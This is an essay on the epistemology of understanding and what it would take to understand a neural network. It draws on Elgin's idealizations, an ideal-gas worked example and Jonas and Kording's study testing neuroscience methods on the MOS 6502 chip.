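# What it takes to understand an artificial agent: standards of explanation and transfer

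## Knowing facts and understanding a system

Philosophers usually treat understanding as an intellectual achievement comparable to knowledge, and often as a greater one. A person can know many facts about a machine without understanding how it works. This difference matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because engineers build modern AI systems by running a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing the system line by line. They can then run the system, copy it and read every number in it without being able to say how it reaches its answers. Interpretability researchers study the insides of such systems to try to explain this. How good their explanation must be before anyone can truthfully claim to understand the system is partly a philosophical question.

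The epistemologist Duncan Pritchard illustrates the gap between knowing and understanding with a house fire. In the version that Stephen Grimm gives in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (2014), a family comes home to find its house burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and believes him when he says that the wiring was faulty. Since the chief is a reliable source, the boy now knows that faulty wiring caused the fire. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, whereas his father can think of a bad connection heating up and igniting whatever is around it. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why. Grimm suggests that a boy with so little idea of what faulty wiring is may not grasp the chief's sentence well enough to believe it, in which case he lacks the knowledge too. For the sake of argument, though, Grimm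 grants that the boy knows the cause.

Understanding-why means grasping why something is so, rather than only knowing that it is so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* illustrates it with the sentence "I understand why the house burnt down." Objectual understanding is understanding of a topic or a system as a connected whole. People claim it when they say that they understand quantum mechanics, the American Civil War or a particular neural network. Baumberger argues in *Types of understanding* that neither kind reduces to the other. In AI, for example, an engineer may find out why a chatbot gave one strange answer, say because a stray phrase in the prompt set it off, and still have little idea how the rest of the system works.

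Objectual understanding also comes in degrees. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, a person must be sufficiently committed to a theory of a subject to understand it. Her understanding is better the more use she can make of the theory, the better the theory fits the facts, and the better justified she is in relying on it.

### What understanding adds to knowledge

Aristotle held that to understand why something is so is simply to know its cause. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, reports that philosophers of science have mostly kept the idea that understanding is a type of knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, found that virtually every major epistemologist who had thought seriously about the matter rejected this idea, but he defended it.

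If the boy in Pritchard's story knows the cause but still lacks understanding, then understanding must require something more. Wayne Riggs and Jonathan Kvanvig look for it in how pieces of information are connected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Kvanvig holds that a person who understands a subject grasps the explanatory and conceptual connections between the items of information in it. A student who knows every date in a chapter on the Civil War but can't say how any of the events affected the others doesn't grasp those connections. Kvanvig requires the information to be true, but he allows that someone may have acquired it largely by luck. He imagines a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turns every falsehood in a bad history of the Comanche into a truth. He thinks she understands the subject because her resulting picture of it is accurate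 and well connected. Pritchard, Grimm and Kareem Khalifa find it implausible that anyone comes to understand the world through so much luck.

Khalifa and Michael Strevens emphasize having a correct explanation. Strevens treats an explanation as an argument whose premises entail what is to be explained. When the argument is of the right sort, the entailment mirrors a causal process, so someone who sees why the conclusion must follow thereby grasps how the cause necessitates the effect, or something close to it. Khalifa identifies scientific understanding with scientific knowledge of an explanation. He agrees that this takes abilities, but he regards them as the ordinary ones scientists use to test explanations and discard those that fail. On this view, the boy has only part of an explanation, because he can name the cause but lacks the steps that connect it to the effect.

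Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so takes "cognitive control" over the relation between a reason and what it supports, which means being able to draw inferences from it and to get similar cases right. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone believes both the conclusion and the reason on an authority's word. She may still have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions.

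Hills also thinks that a person can keep this ability after losing the knowledge. In an example that Hannon discusses, a reader works out from a history book why Napoleon was a great general, and can also explain the success of Wellington and Marlborough. A teacher he trusts then tells him, purely out of dislike, that Napoleon was not a great general. The reader ignores the teacher. Hills says that the reader still understands, even though the teacher's claim has undercut his justification. Hannon does not share this intuition and wonders how much anyone should rely on it.

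Grimm tries to keep the Aristotelian view by asking what "knowing a cause" amounts to. Someone who reads off a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows a necessary truth. She may still fail to see that the sum had to be 293, and telling her so does not help, since she can accept that on trust too. Knowledge of causes is ambiguous in the same way. A person can assent to a sentence that names the cause, as the boy does, or can grasp how the effect depends on the cause. Grimm concludes that people primarily understand the causal relationships themselves, not propositions about them. In later work, he compares this grasp to a map with movable values, which lets a person anticipate how changing one variable will or will not change the others.

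Philosophers still disagree about whether the abilities constitute understanding or only accompany it, but this matters less in practice than it might, since most of them would examine a candidate in much the same way. They would ask her what would have happened if something had been different. James Woodward holds that the ability to answer such questions underlies all talk of "seeing" and "grasping", as Chen, Grimm and colleagues explain in *Machine understanding*. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. To grasp an account, in this sense, is to be able to use it to infer, predict, explain and act, as well as repeat it. A feeling of having understood is a poor substitute, since the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often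 believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

### The parts of a neural network

To put such questions about an AI system, one needs names for its parts. A neural network is a long calculation. A picture or a piece of text enters as lists of numbers, and a series of layers turns these, one layer after another, into new lists, until the last layer yields an output. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies the numbers coming in by its own set of weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. For a unit with two inputs:

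h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

With weights of 0.5 and −1, a constant of 4 and inputs of 2 and 3, the unit's value h is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. If the second input rises to 6, the sum is −1 and h is 0. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The units' values, such as h, are the network's activations, and they change with every input.

Large language models are transformers, a type of network that contains attention heads. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token at each layer. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" q from the current token's list and a "key" k from the list of each token that the current one may draw on. Queries and keys are themselves lists of d numbers. Each of those tokens receives a share in proportion to exp(q·k/√d), and the shares add up to one. The head mixes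 information from the tokens according to their shares and adds the mixture to the current token's list. A head's attention pattern is where it puts its largest shares.

A feature is something the network represents internally, such as that the text is in French or that an image contains a dog's ear. The word also refers to the internal pattern that represents it. Features rarely correspond one-to-one with units, since a feature often spreads over many units and a unit often takes part in several features. Researchers therefore use auxiliary networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to break activations into features that people can interpret. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task.

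None of this shows whether a given feature affects the model's output. A pattern might appear whenever the text is in French but play no part in producing the French reply. Researchers test for this with interventions. They change an internal part of the network, for example by setting a head's output to zero or copying in activations from a different input, and observe what changes downstream. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but answers "Rome" after a researcher copies in activations from a sentence about the Colosseum. Then the copied activations affected the choice of city.

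Researchers can use features, circuits and interventions to attempt a mechanistic explanation, which shows how organised parts and their activities produce a behaviour. For example, a bicycle moves because the pedals turn the crank, the crank pulls the chain, and the chain turns the rear wheel. The parts must be real and do what the explanation claims, and their arrangement must account for the result. Someone who learns that a model writes good French because its training data contained a lot of French has learned a true cause but, like the boy in the fire chief example, still doesn't understand how that cause produces the result.

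### Why full access leaves a network opaque

The interpretability company Goodfire points out in *on optimism for interpretability* that researchers who have a copy of a model have complete access to its weights, activations and attention patterns, but don't know how to look at them.

Part of the trouble is quantity. A language model with seven billion weights is small by current standards, yet reading one weight a second nonstop would take about 220 years. The philosopher Paul Humphreys described a similar difficulty with computer simulations. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its results deserve belief. The opacity is essential if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, so a calculation can be available for inspection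 in a file and still be opaque to every human who reads it.

Besides being numerous, the weights are unlabeled, and what each one contributes depends on thousands of others. A reader with unlimited patience would finish with a complete list of tiny causes but wouldn't know which of them together form a part worth naming. Her problem is nearly the opposite of the boy's, since he knows the right cause at a useful level of description but not how it works.

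Observing a system's outputs does not settle the matter either. Chen and colleagues, who write about what machines understand, compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations, and the other computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a test where air resistance matters, the table gets 83% of the answers right and the equation 76%, but the two can perform identically on cases that the table covers and where friction is negligible.

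The example also applies to a person studying one of the programs. If she uses the equation to explain the table's answers, she will predict them well within that range but be wrong about how the program produces them. Her explanation has behavioural faithfulness, because the outputs it predicts match the system's outputs, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness, because its steps do not match the system's internal steps. An intervention would expose the mistake, since changing the table's entry for three seconds makes one answer wrong, whereas changing g in the equation would make nearly all of them wrong.

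Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that the opacity of AI systems keeps them out of many financial and safety-critical uses, because developers cannot fully set limits on a system's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He adds that the law requires decisions in mortgage assessment to be explainable, which bars the use of opaque models.

### Learning about a network and learning through one

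Using a network to understand something else is different from understanding the network itself. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A map of Midtown Manhattan is normally a vehicle, because people use it to understand how the streets are laid out. It becomes an object only when someone gets curious about its colours and typefaces. A network that doctors use to study skin cancer is also a vehicle, but it becomes the object when an interpretability researcher studies the network itself.

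How far understanding a system depends on knowing facts about it is disputed. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) notes Emily Sullivan's argument that people can gain understanding of a phenomenon from a model without knowing every detail of its computation. One of her examples is a network that identifies melanomas in photographs of skin lesions. Its inner workings are obscure, but there is already good medical evidence connecting a lesion's appearance with the disease, and in Sullivan's view that evidence determines how much anyone can learn from the model. She calls a shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty" and considers it a worse obstacle than the network's opacity.

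Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that Sullivan's claim is tenable but modest if a weak kind of understanding is enough. They think that ignorance of the network does limit what people can understand through it when the aim is to explain the phenomenon. The reply is persuasive for the melanoma case. A doctor who cannot tell which properties of a lesion the network responds to may have a reliable verdict and good reason to trust it, but she has no new explanation of how a melanoma differs from a harmless mole. Sullivan's argument also does not make it easier to understand the network itself.

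### Two standards for understanding an artificial agent

Two proposed standards for understanding an artificial agent come from the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams research AI safety questions. In 2023, a team there examined two research frameworks. One, described in *Positive Attractors* (Kralisch, teahorse and colleagues, 2023), looks for features that would pull an AI system towards safe behaviour. The other concerns architectures that people can interpret from the outset, and it came with the suggestion that a clearer idea of understanding would let people demand more of interpretability research.

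The proposal sets out two possible requirements for understanding an agent. First, people may need a holistic grasp of the causal streams that run from computation to output. This draws on Riggs's idea that understanding is a matter of seeing how things relate within a whole. Second, a person may need to understand the agent flexibly enough to manipulate what she has understood and apply it to another agent in a different context. This draws on Catherine Elgin, a philosopher who also holds that simplified models can advance understanding. Nobody has shown that either condition is necessary.

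The example of the burnt house does not show that understanding why something happened requires a grasp of the whole system. The father understands why his house burned down without understanding the whole electrical system, let alone the whole house. Whole-system grasp is better read as a condition on objectual understanding, and even there it needs a limit, because no one can grasp how every weight affects every possible output. It is reasonable to require a grasp of the relevant causal paths and how they work together, and which paths are relevant depends on what the understanding is for. Zhu and colleagues make adequacy relative to the recipient, the object and the purpose, so a materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their different responsibilities. They add that what is true does not vary with the recipient, so a modest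 purpose excuses an incomplete account but not a false one.

The philosophical examples support wieldability better, though less than they first seem to. The person who can't answer about fish fails because their knowledge is inflexible, and the mechanic succeeds with an engine that is new to her. But fish are not very different from cattle for this purpose, and most car engines work on the same few principles. Two neural networks may share an architecture, but training determines the rest separately in each. If universality holds, meaning that different networks learn similar features and circuits, then the interpretability researcher is in the mechanic's position. If it fails, she might understand one network thoroughly and find that little of what she learned applies to the next. It would be odd to conclude from this that she had never understood the first.

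That possibility counts against making transfer, applying what someone learned from one system to another, a strict requirement. Transfer could still be good evidence of understanding. Chen and colleagues ask whether a benchmark score constitutes a machine's understanding or only indicates it, and the same question applies to a researcher who succeeds with a second network. The answer may depend on what she carries over. A finding, such as the layout of a particular circuit, either holds in the new network or doesn't. A tool for locating circuits can work even where the old finding fails, and a person's skill in framing and testing explanations can still be useful when both fail.

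## Elgin's account and the ideal gas

Catherine Elgin built her theory of understanding to fit science, where people constantly rely on statements they know to be false. Astronomers treat planets as points with no size, and some biologists calculate with infinite populations. In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), Elgin argued against factivity, the requirement that an account must be true to give understanding, because that requirement doesn't fit this kind of science. She developed her alternative in *True Enough* (2017). In *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023), she still holds that models and idealizations give scientists objectual understanding, which therefore can't consist only of true beliefs.

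Large neural networks present a similar problem, because any explanation a person can grasp has to leave out or distort most of the network. Some writers defend simplified explanations of classifiers as idealizations. But a distortion that helps with one question can mislead on another, so it matters what makes a distortion acceptable.

### How the account works

For Elgin, an account is a set of commitments that bear on a topic and support one another. An account of gases might include the gas laws, a picture of molecules in motion, ways of measuring pressure, and a sense of how precise an answer needs to be. Malfatti (2020) points out in *Introduction to the topical collection "True enough?"* that the commitments include methods, values and goals as well as descriptions. On Elgin's view, a person understands a topic when she is committed to a comprehensive and well-linked account of it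 that rests on fact, responds to evidence, and lets her draw non-trivial inferences. Her understanding of why one particular thing happened derives from her understanding of the topic.

The commitment is acceptance rather than belief, a distinction Elgin takes from the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. Elgin (2020, *Replies*) explains that to accept a statement is to be willing and able to use it in inference or action when trying to find something out. For the length of a calculation, a physicist can accept, without believing it, that gas molecules do not attract one another.

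Acceptance still requires more than familiarity. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, describes Stella, a creationist professor who teaches evolutionary theory expertly but thinks it false. Gordon suggests that Stella understands evolution anyway. Elgin replies that Stella understands the theory, much as a historian of science understands the theory of phlogiston, but does not understand how the diversity of life came about. Similarly, an engineer can master a published explanation of a neural network but be unwilling to rely on that explanation for anything.

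Elgin holds that grasping an account means knowing how to use it, and that getting the right result by accident does not count. Her example is a driver from small-town Kansas who waits at every red light in New York City because the traffic frightens her. The city bans right turns on red, so she complies with the law, but she has never heard of the ban and does not know how to obey it. Gordon objects that Elgin ties know-how too closely to following rules. Her example is the figure skater Ulrich Salchow, who introduced the jump now named after him in 1909. Gordon says he showed great skill by doing something the existing standards did not cover. Elgin answers that rules usually leave room for invention, as the rules of chess do for a new gambit.

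Some statements in a good account are felicitous falsehoods, which are untrue but help understanding because of how they depart from the truth. They do this through exemplification. A swatch of cloth in a tailor's catalogue has a size, an age and a price, but it exemplifies only its colour and texture, meaning that it has those properties and draws attention to them. A model can likewise exemplify a feature it shares with the thing it represents. The Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics, for example, describes how gene variants would redistribute from one generation to the next if selection, migration, mutation and chance had no effect. These factors do affect real populations, but leaving them out isolates what redistribution alone contributes. Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, a paper that preceded the book, adds that theories containing such falsehoods have testable consequences, so the facts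 can still count against them.

Reflective equilibrium justifies an account. People reach it by adjusting their commitments until each is reasonable in light of the rest and the whole is at least as reasonable as any available alternative. Elgin illustrates this with the theft of a student's Latin book. None of the witnesses is reliable alone, but their statements reinforce one another enough to support an account of the theft. The process can also discredit an account. Elgin discusses the five teenagers whom New York courts wrongly convicted after a 1989 attack on a jogger in Central Park. The police had coerced the confessions, which contradicted one another, and the defendants could not have travelled between the two crime scenes in the time available. She argues that the prosecution's story failed as a whole, regardless of whether any single piece of evidence was true.

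Elgin asks whether an account as a whole is in reflective equilibrium, and does not require every sentence in it to be true. Physicists can model the atomic nucleus as a liquid drop for some purposes and as a rigid shell for others. The two descriptions would contradict each other if taken literally, but each is acceptable within limits.

de Regt (2018), in *True Enough*, a review that shares the book's title, finds the role of truth in all this rather vague. Elgin says that understanding has to answer to the facts, but she also makes acceptability depend on whether a statement belongs to an account in reflective equilibrium. Baumberger and Georg Brun, whose argument Malfatti summarises, think that equilibrium is not enough when someone understands a subject through a theory. She must also be able to use the theory, and the theory must objectively answer to the facts. Their last condition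 seems right for neural networks. An explanation of a network can hang together and be the best anyone has while still describing steps that the network does not take. Elgin could say that a failed intervention would upset the equilibrium, but that only happens once somebody has tried the intervention.

### One mole of carbon dioxide

The ideal gas shows how much a falsehood can help and where it stops helping. The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. The van der Waals equation corrects it for two facts about molecules, and for one mole it reads:

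(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

The constant a represents the attraction between molecules and b the room that they take up. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.59 L²·atm/mol² and b about 0.0427 L/mol. At 300 K, RT is about 24.6 L·atm, and the two equations give these pressures for one mole:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Excess of ideal over van der Waals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.001 atm | 0.997 atm | 0.4% |
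| 0.5 litre | 49.2 atm | 39.5 atm | 25% |

At half a litre, the molecules' own volume alone would raise the pressure from 49.2 to 53.8 atm, and the attraction between them then lowers it by 14.4 atm. At 24.6 litres, these corrections are about +0.002 and −0.006 atm.

Whether the ideal gas law is true enough therefore depends partly on the conditions and on how much error one can tolerate. An error of 0.4% is harmless in a classroom demonstration. But suppose a technician reads 39.5 atm on a half-litre cylinder of carbon dioxide and uses the ideal law to calculate how much gas is inside. She will get 0.8 moles, whereas the van der Waals equation gives 1 mole.

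Whether the ideal gas model is good enough also depends on the question, since a small numerical error on one question doesn't guarantee that the model will help with another. Carbon dioxide at room temperature cools when it expands through a valve. An ideal gas would not, because the cooling comes from the attraction between molecules, which the model leaves out. The model therefore doesn't help explain the cooling, even at 24.6 litres, where it gives the pressure almost exactly.

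*Non-Factive Understanding*, by Doyle, Egan and colleagues, draws a further distinction between the law and the assumptions behind it. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and quantity, and does not mention molecules. The false assumption, that the particles do not interact, belongs to the molecular model from which physicists derive the law. Elgin's wording does not separate the two, so some of her critics have defended the law when they should have been discussing the model. For carbon dioxide, the law is nearly true at 24.6 litres, but the assumption that the molecules do not attract one another is as false as it is at half a litre. The molecules are further apart at the larger volume, so their attraction has less effect on the pressure.

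The derivation shows what the false assumption contributes. It begins with the partition function Z, which adds up all the states that the gas could be in, weighting each by exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the state and k is Boltzmann's constant. If the particles do not affect one another, this sum splits into N factors, one for each particle. Each factor is proportional to the volume, because a particle with twice the room has twice as many places to be. Z is then proportional to V^N at a fixed temperature, and the pressure follows:

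P = kT × d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V

This is the ideal gas law, since Nk equals nR. If the particles interact, the energy of each depends on where all the others are, and the factor V^N becomes an enormous sum over their possible arrangements. The simple connection between pressure and available room is still there but much harder to see.

### Does understanding require truth?

Jonathan Kvanvig allows false beliefs at the edges of a person's understanding but not at its centre. To make this more precise, Gordon proposes that a belief is central if being wrong about it would make a person significantly less reliable at making predictions or manipulating information about the topic. She gives the example of Copernicus, whose mistake about the sun's absolute position did not undermine his understanding of the relation between the earth and the sun.

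Elgin replies that this may work for the sun's position but works less well for another of Copernicus's errors, his belief that the earth's orbit is circular. She adds that scientists who understand gases at all do so through a highly idealized model, and that nobody can plausibly treat that model as peripheral to their understanding.

The carbon dioxide figures suggest that Gordon and Elgin disagree less than they appear to in this exchange. By Gordon's criterion, a mistaken belief that the molecules do not attract one another would be peripheral to predicting the pressure at 24.6 litres, where it causes almost no error, and central at half a litre, where it causes a large one. Elgin would likewise call the assumption true enough at 24.6 litres but not at half a litre. They still disagree about what to call the assumption when it is harmless, but both would give the same advice to someone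 deciding whether to rely on it.

Kareem Khalifa's view that scientific understanding is knowledge of an explanation seems to require truth, since nobody can know what is false. Yet he, Doyle and two others wrote *Non-Factive Understanding*, which sides with Elgin on the ideal gas. They reconcile the two positions by arguing that it can be true that a set of assumptions explains the gas law even though one of the assumptions is false. They conclude that the case does not refute veritism, the view that only true belief has ultimate value in inquiry, but they do not claim to have established veritism. Elgin rejects veritism and also denies that all understanding comes from explanations. Someone who can work an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may be able to show why planets sometimes appear to move backwards and what would happen if Mercury were further from the sun, without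 being able to explain either.

Michael Strevens takes a middle position. He holds that understanding requires a correct explanation, and in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024) he argues that grasping an explanation roughly means being able to recognise instances of the properties it mentions. He can accommodate the ideal gas because he treats an idealization as a way of marking what makes no difference. When a physicist sets the attraction between molecules to zero and still gets the law, she shows something true, that attraction is irrelevant to the law.

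Elgin agrees that good models concentrate on what makes a difference, but she points out that leaving everything else out takes a model further from the truth, and that putting it back would hinder understanding. Strevens's reading has the advantage of making clear when the ideal gas model fails. At a volume of half a litre, the attraction between molecules does make a difference to the pressure, so setting it to zero would wrongly treat it as irrelevant.

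Another objection is that understanding improves as equations become more accurate, so the ideal gas law is only a step toward a more accurate one. Moti Mizrahi argues this using the van der Waals equation, which covers a wider range of temperatures and pressures and explains why real gases deviate from the ideal law. Doyle and colleagues reply that the van der Waals equation is a different law with its own derivation, so understanding it better need not mean understanding the ideal gas law better.

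They take more seriously an objection based on the virial expansion, a series that physicists can make as accurate as they like by adding terms for interactions between pairs of molecules, triplets and so on:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

As the volume grows, the extra terms shrink towards zero, leaving the ideal gas law, which explains why ignoring the interactions works. Doyle and colleagues reply that this derivation needs an idealization too, because it treats the volume and the number of particles as if they approached infinity. It also requires harder calculations. They think the two derivations are about equally good, with the simple one making it more obvious that interactions are irrelevant and the longer one making it clearer why. This is a good defence if the aim is to understand why the ideal gas law holds, but it does not help the technician, who wants to understand the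 gas in her cylinder.

More recent critics try to separate the truth in a model from the falsehoods that surround it. Insa Lawler compares felicitous falsehoods to a ladder that people need to climb a wall but can leave behind at the top. On her view, falsehoods help people reach an understanding but are not part of its content. Elgin writes that "We understand in terms of our models, not despite them." She doubts that anyone can leave the ladder behind, because the model may be the only thing that connects the explanation with the phenomena and gives people a reason to believe it.

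Collin Rice thinks that scientists extract true information about what would happen if things were different. Elgin objects that much information of this kind is trivial. Anyone who knows about pigs and a little aerodynamics can infer that pigs would fly if they had wings, but this teaches them nothing about pigs or flight. Le Bihan, in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, reads Elgin as saying that falsehoods are valuable only for reaching the partial truths in a model. Elgin rejects this reading. She counts a partly true statement as false, and she thinks a model further from the truth is sometimes better to reason with.

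Nawar (2021), in *Veritism Refuted?*, suggests replacing the false statement with a true one, such as "approximately, PV = nRT" or "as an idealization, PV = nRT". Elgin answers that these may be worth believing but mostly can't serve the same function. The first will sometimes serve as a premise, but a physicist cannot derive a pressure from the second. Nawar also points out that Elgin has not proved that science will always need felicitous falsehoods. She concedes this, and says only that nobody yet knows how to eliminate them and that scientists show no wish to. Ross, in *The truth about better understanding?*, goes further than most of these critics and defends a strictly factive theory.

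Lawler's view seems right about carbon dioxide. Physicists have the van der Waals equation and the virial expansion, so they can say which parts of the ideal model to trust and why the rest does no harm. Elgin's doubt about the ladder is more persuasive where nobody has a more accurate account to compare the model with. Researchers who simplify a neural network can check the simplification against the network itself through tests and interventions, although each test covers only the inputs and changes they try.

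### What it means to wield an understanding

The AI Safety Camp proposal cites page 33 of *True Enough* for its second standard, transfer to another agent. Elgin's sentences about wielding set a less demanding standard. Robin Bloomfield's *Understanding: reframing automation and assurance* (2026) quotes her as saying that a person with an understanding of a proposition can "wield it to further her cognitive (and perhaps practical) ends". On her account, understanding a topic likewise includes being able to use whatever one's view of it makes available. Later in *True Enough*, in a sentence Gordon quotes, she describes wielding one's commitments as knowing "how to draw the inferences and perform the actions that the understanding licenses".

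Neither passage mentions a second system. The commitments a person must wield are those that bear on the topic she understands, and the inferences are those that her understanding supports. Elgin's examples fit this reading. The person with the orrery has to show what would happen if Mercury were further from the sun, which is a new question about the same solar system. In another example, a physician learns from an intern that a patient has pancreatic cancer but has not looked at the test results herself. Gordon argues that she is not yet in a position to give the diagnosis, because an expert should be able to answer the patient's detailed and hypothetical questions about his own condition. Elgin calls this an important insight.

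How far the requirement reaches depends on how broad the topic is. A chemist who claims to understand gases should be able to say something about nitrogen as well as carbon dioxide. If she claims only to understand the gas in one cylinder of carbon dioxide, she doesn't need to know about nitrogen. Similarly, a researcher who claims to understand how transformers do arithmetic should be able to say something about how a second transformer does it, but one who claims to understand only a single model instance (one trained network) need not. Gordon thinks that even within a topic, a person need not be able to draw every inference. In her example, a chemist with a mental block about one obscure element still understands chemistry, but she wouldn't if she couldn't work out basic reactions.

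The proposal's step to "another agent in a different context" therefore goes beyond Elgin's text unless the topic already includes both agents. Other parts of her work bear on transfer, but not all of them favour it. In her later book *Epistemic Ecology*, she makes the acceptability of a commitment depend largely on the resources it provides for further inquiry, and a finding about one agent that helps with the next would be such a resource. But she says in her replies that literal truths stay true in new contexts, whereas approximations and felicitous falsehoods often hold only within limits. The ideal gas model, for example, can fail for the same gas when conditions change. Likewise, a simplified explanation that is true enough for one network may not be true enough for another, and the person applying it may not notice.

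Some idealizations do work for systems other than the ones they were developed for. Doyle and colleagues describe how physicists applied the assumption of non-interacting particles to liquid helium, where it is false because the atoms of a liquid interact strongly. The model predicts that helium will enter an unusual quantum state at 3.3 K. Experiments find a change at 2.17 K, below which helium flows without friction. The predicted temperature is about 50% too high, but the model is right that a transition occurs. The physicists had carried over a way of building a model, and they still had to find out by experiment how well it worked. De Regt's own test of understanding is whether scientists can see roughly what follows from a theory without calculating exactly. This test also concerns skill in using a theory and does not require a second system.

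### Elgin's theory in safety assurance

Bloomfield applies Elgin's theory to people who must decide whether a critical system is safe enough to use. Engineers support such decisions with an assurance case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is dependable enough for a particular purpose. Bloomfield worries that software can now produce these documents faster than anyone can understand them. Reviewers may read a fluent document and think they understand the system, then discover that they don't only when someone asks them to explain it step by step.

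He proposes two documents in response. An Understanding Basis is an argument that the available understanding is sufficient for a specific decision. It sets out the supporting evidence, the idealizations the argument relies on and what could defeat it, so that others can challenge and revise it. A Personal Understanding Statement differs from an assurance case because it is about a person's understanding rather than the system itself. In it, an individual developer or decision maker says what they understand about the system, its evidence and the remaining doubts, and why they think that is enough.

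Both documents concern one decision about a particular system in its context, so Bloomfield uses Elgin's idea of grasp without requiring transfer. He suggests practical ways to test for grasp. Reviewers might receive a plausible but flawed automated argument, or have to turn a formal argument into a coherent story. They might also have to defend the Understanding Basis without the automated tools that helped them review it. These tests could expose someone who has only learned to repeat an argument, as the boy in the fire chief example can repeat the cause of the fire.

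Bloomfield departs from Elgin in two places. He says understanding cannot do without felicitous falsehoods, a stronger claim than she makes in her reply to Nawar. He also worries that reflective equilibrium favours stability, so that people may force an unprecedented failure into categories they already have. To counter this, he draws on Hannah Arendt's writing about understanding events that break existing categories, and asks engineers to look for signs that their whole framework has stopped working. In the carbon dioxide example, the equivalent would be to state in advance the volume below which nobody should use the ideal gas law. The Understanding Basis has a place for such limits, though engineers would first have to know what they are. Bloomfield calls the work preliminary, and he has not yet run the trials that could show whether either document leads to better decisions.

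## A microprocessor and a logic network with every part known

When researchers can read every number in a neural network but still don't understand it, the network could be too hard to understand or their methods could be inadequate. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested the standard techniques of neuroscience on a computer chip, which engineers already understand. They treated the chip as if it were a brain and checked whether the techniques would recover what computer science students learn about processors.

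The chip was the MOS 6502. It and the nearly identical 6507 ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. A simulator based on this wiring can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and records the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing.

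They knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the arithmetic unit adds them, and the result goes to a register (a small store on the chip) or back to memory. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

### Disabling and recording transistors

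Neuroscientists learn about a brain region partly from what an animal can no longer do after losing it. Jonas and Kording did something similar to the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.)

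Each of the 186 transistors helps with some simple operation, such as adding, that any program can use. Someone who knew nothing about processors might still conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors". If Donkey Kong's start-up code used an instruction that the other two games didn't, the transistors behind that instruction would look specific to Donkey Kong. Testing a fourth game that used the same instruction would reveal the mistake. The experiment shows that the game fails when one of these transistors is stuck on, but it doesn't show what the transistor is for. Similarly, if a language model stops doing some task when a researcher sets an attention head to zero, that doesn't by itself show what the head is for.

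The other methods also found patterns that were real but easy to misread:

- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types according to their connections. Some groups matched a function, such as storing a bit, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- **Tuning.** Some transistors switched on most often at particular brightnesses of the last pixel drawn, much as visual neurons respond to particular sights. None of the five that Jonas and Kording present has a direct role in setting the brightness.
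- **Correlation.** Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that they work independently. A model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how larger groups switched together.
- **Regional averages.** Activity averaged over areas of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- **Granger causality.** This method asks whether one signal's past helps predict another signal. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the effect in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that really work independently.
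- **Compression.** Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for reading or writing memory, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

The chip in the study only had to start three games, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains. But in some ways the test was easier than neuroscience, since the chip is deterministic and has only a few thousand parts, all of them open to any experiment. Jonas and Kording think controlling the program would have helped, because the effects of disabling transistors would have been easier to interpret if the chip had done the same sum at every step. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, since a researcher could then have looked for one. They want findings to carry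 over from one chip to another, as findings in neuroscience should carry over between animals. Such transfer helps show that a pattern isn't an accident of one case.

### Marr's levels and the value of detail

The simulator is a difficult case for the idea that people understand a system if they can say what would have happened had something been different. Someone with the simulator can change a transistor, run the program and get the right answer. But if she can't predict any of the answers herself, she is relying on the simulator much as the boy relied on the fire chief's word about the wiring. She would also fail de Regt's test, because she has to run the full calculation every time.

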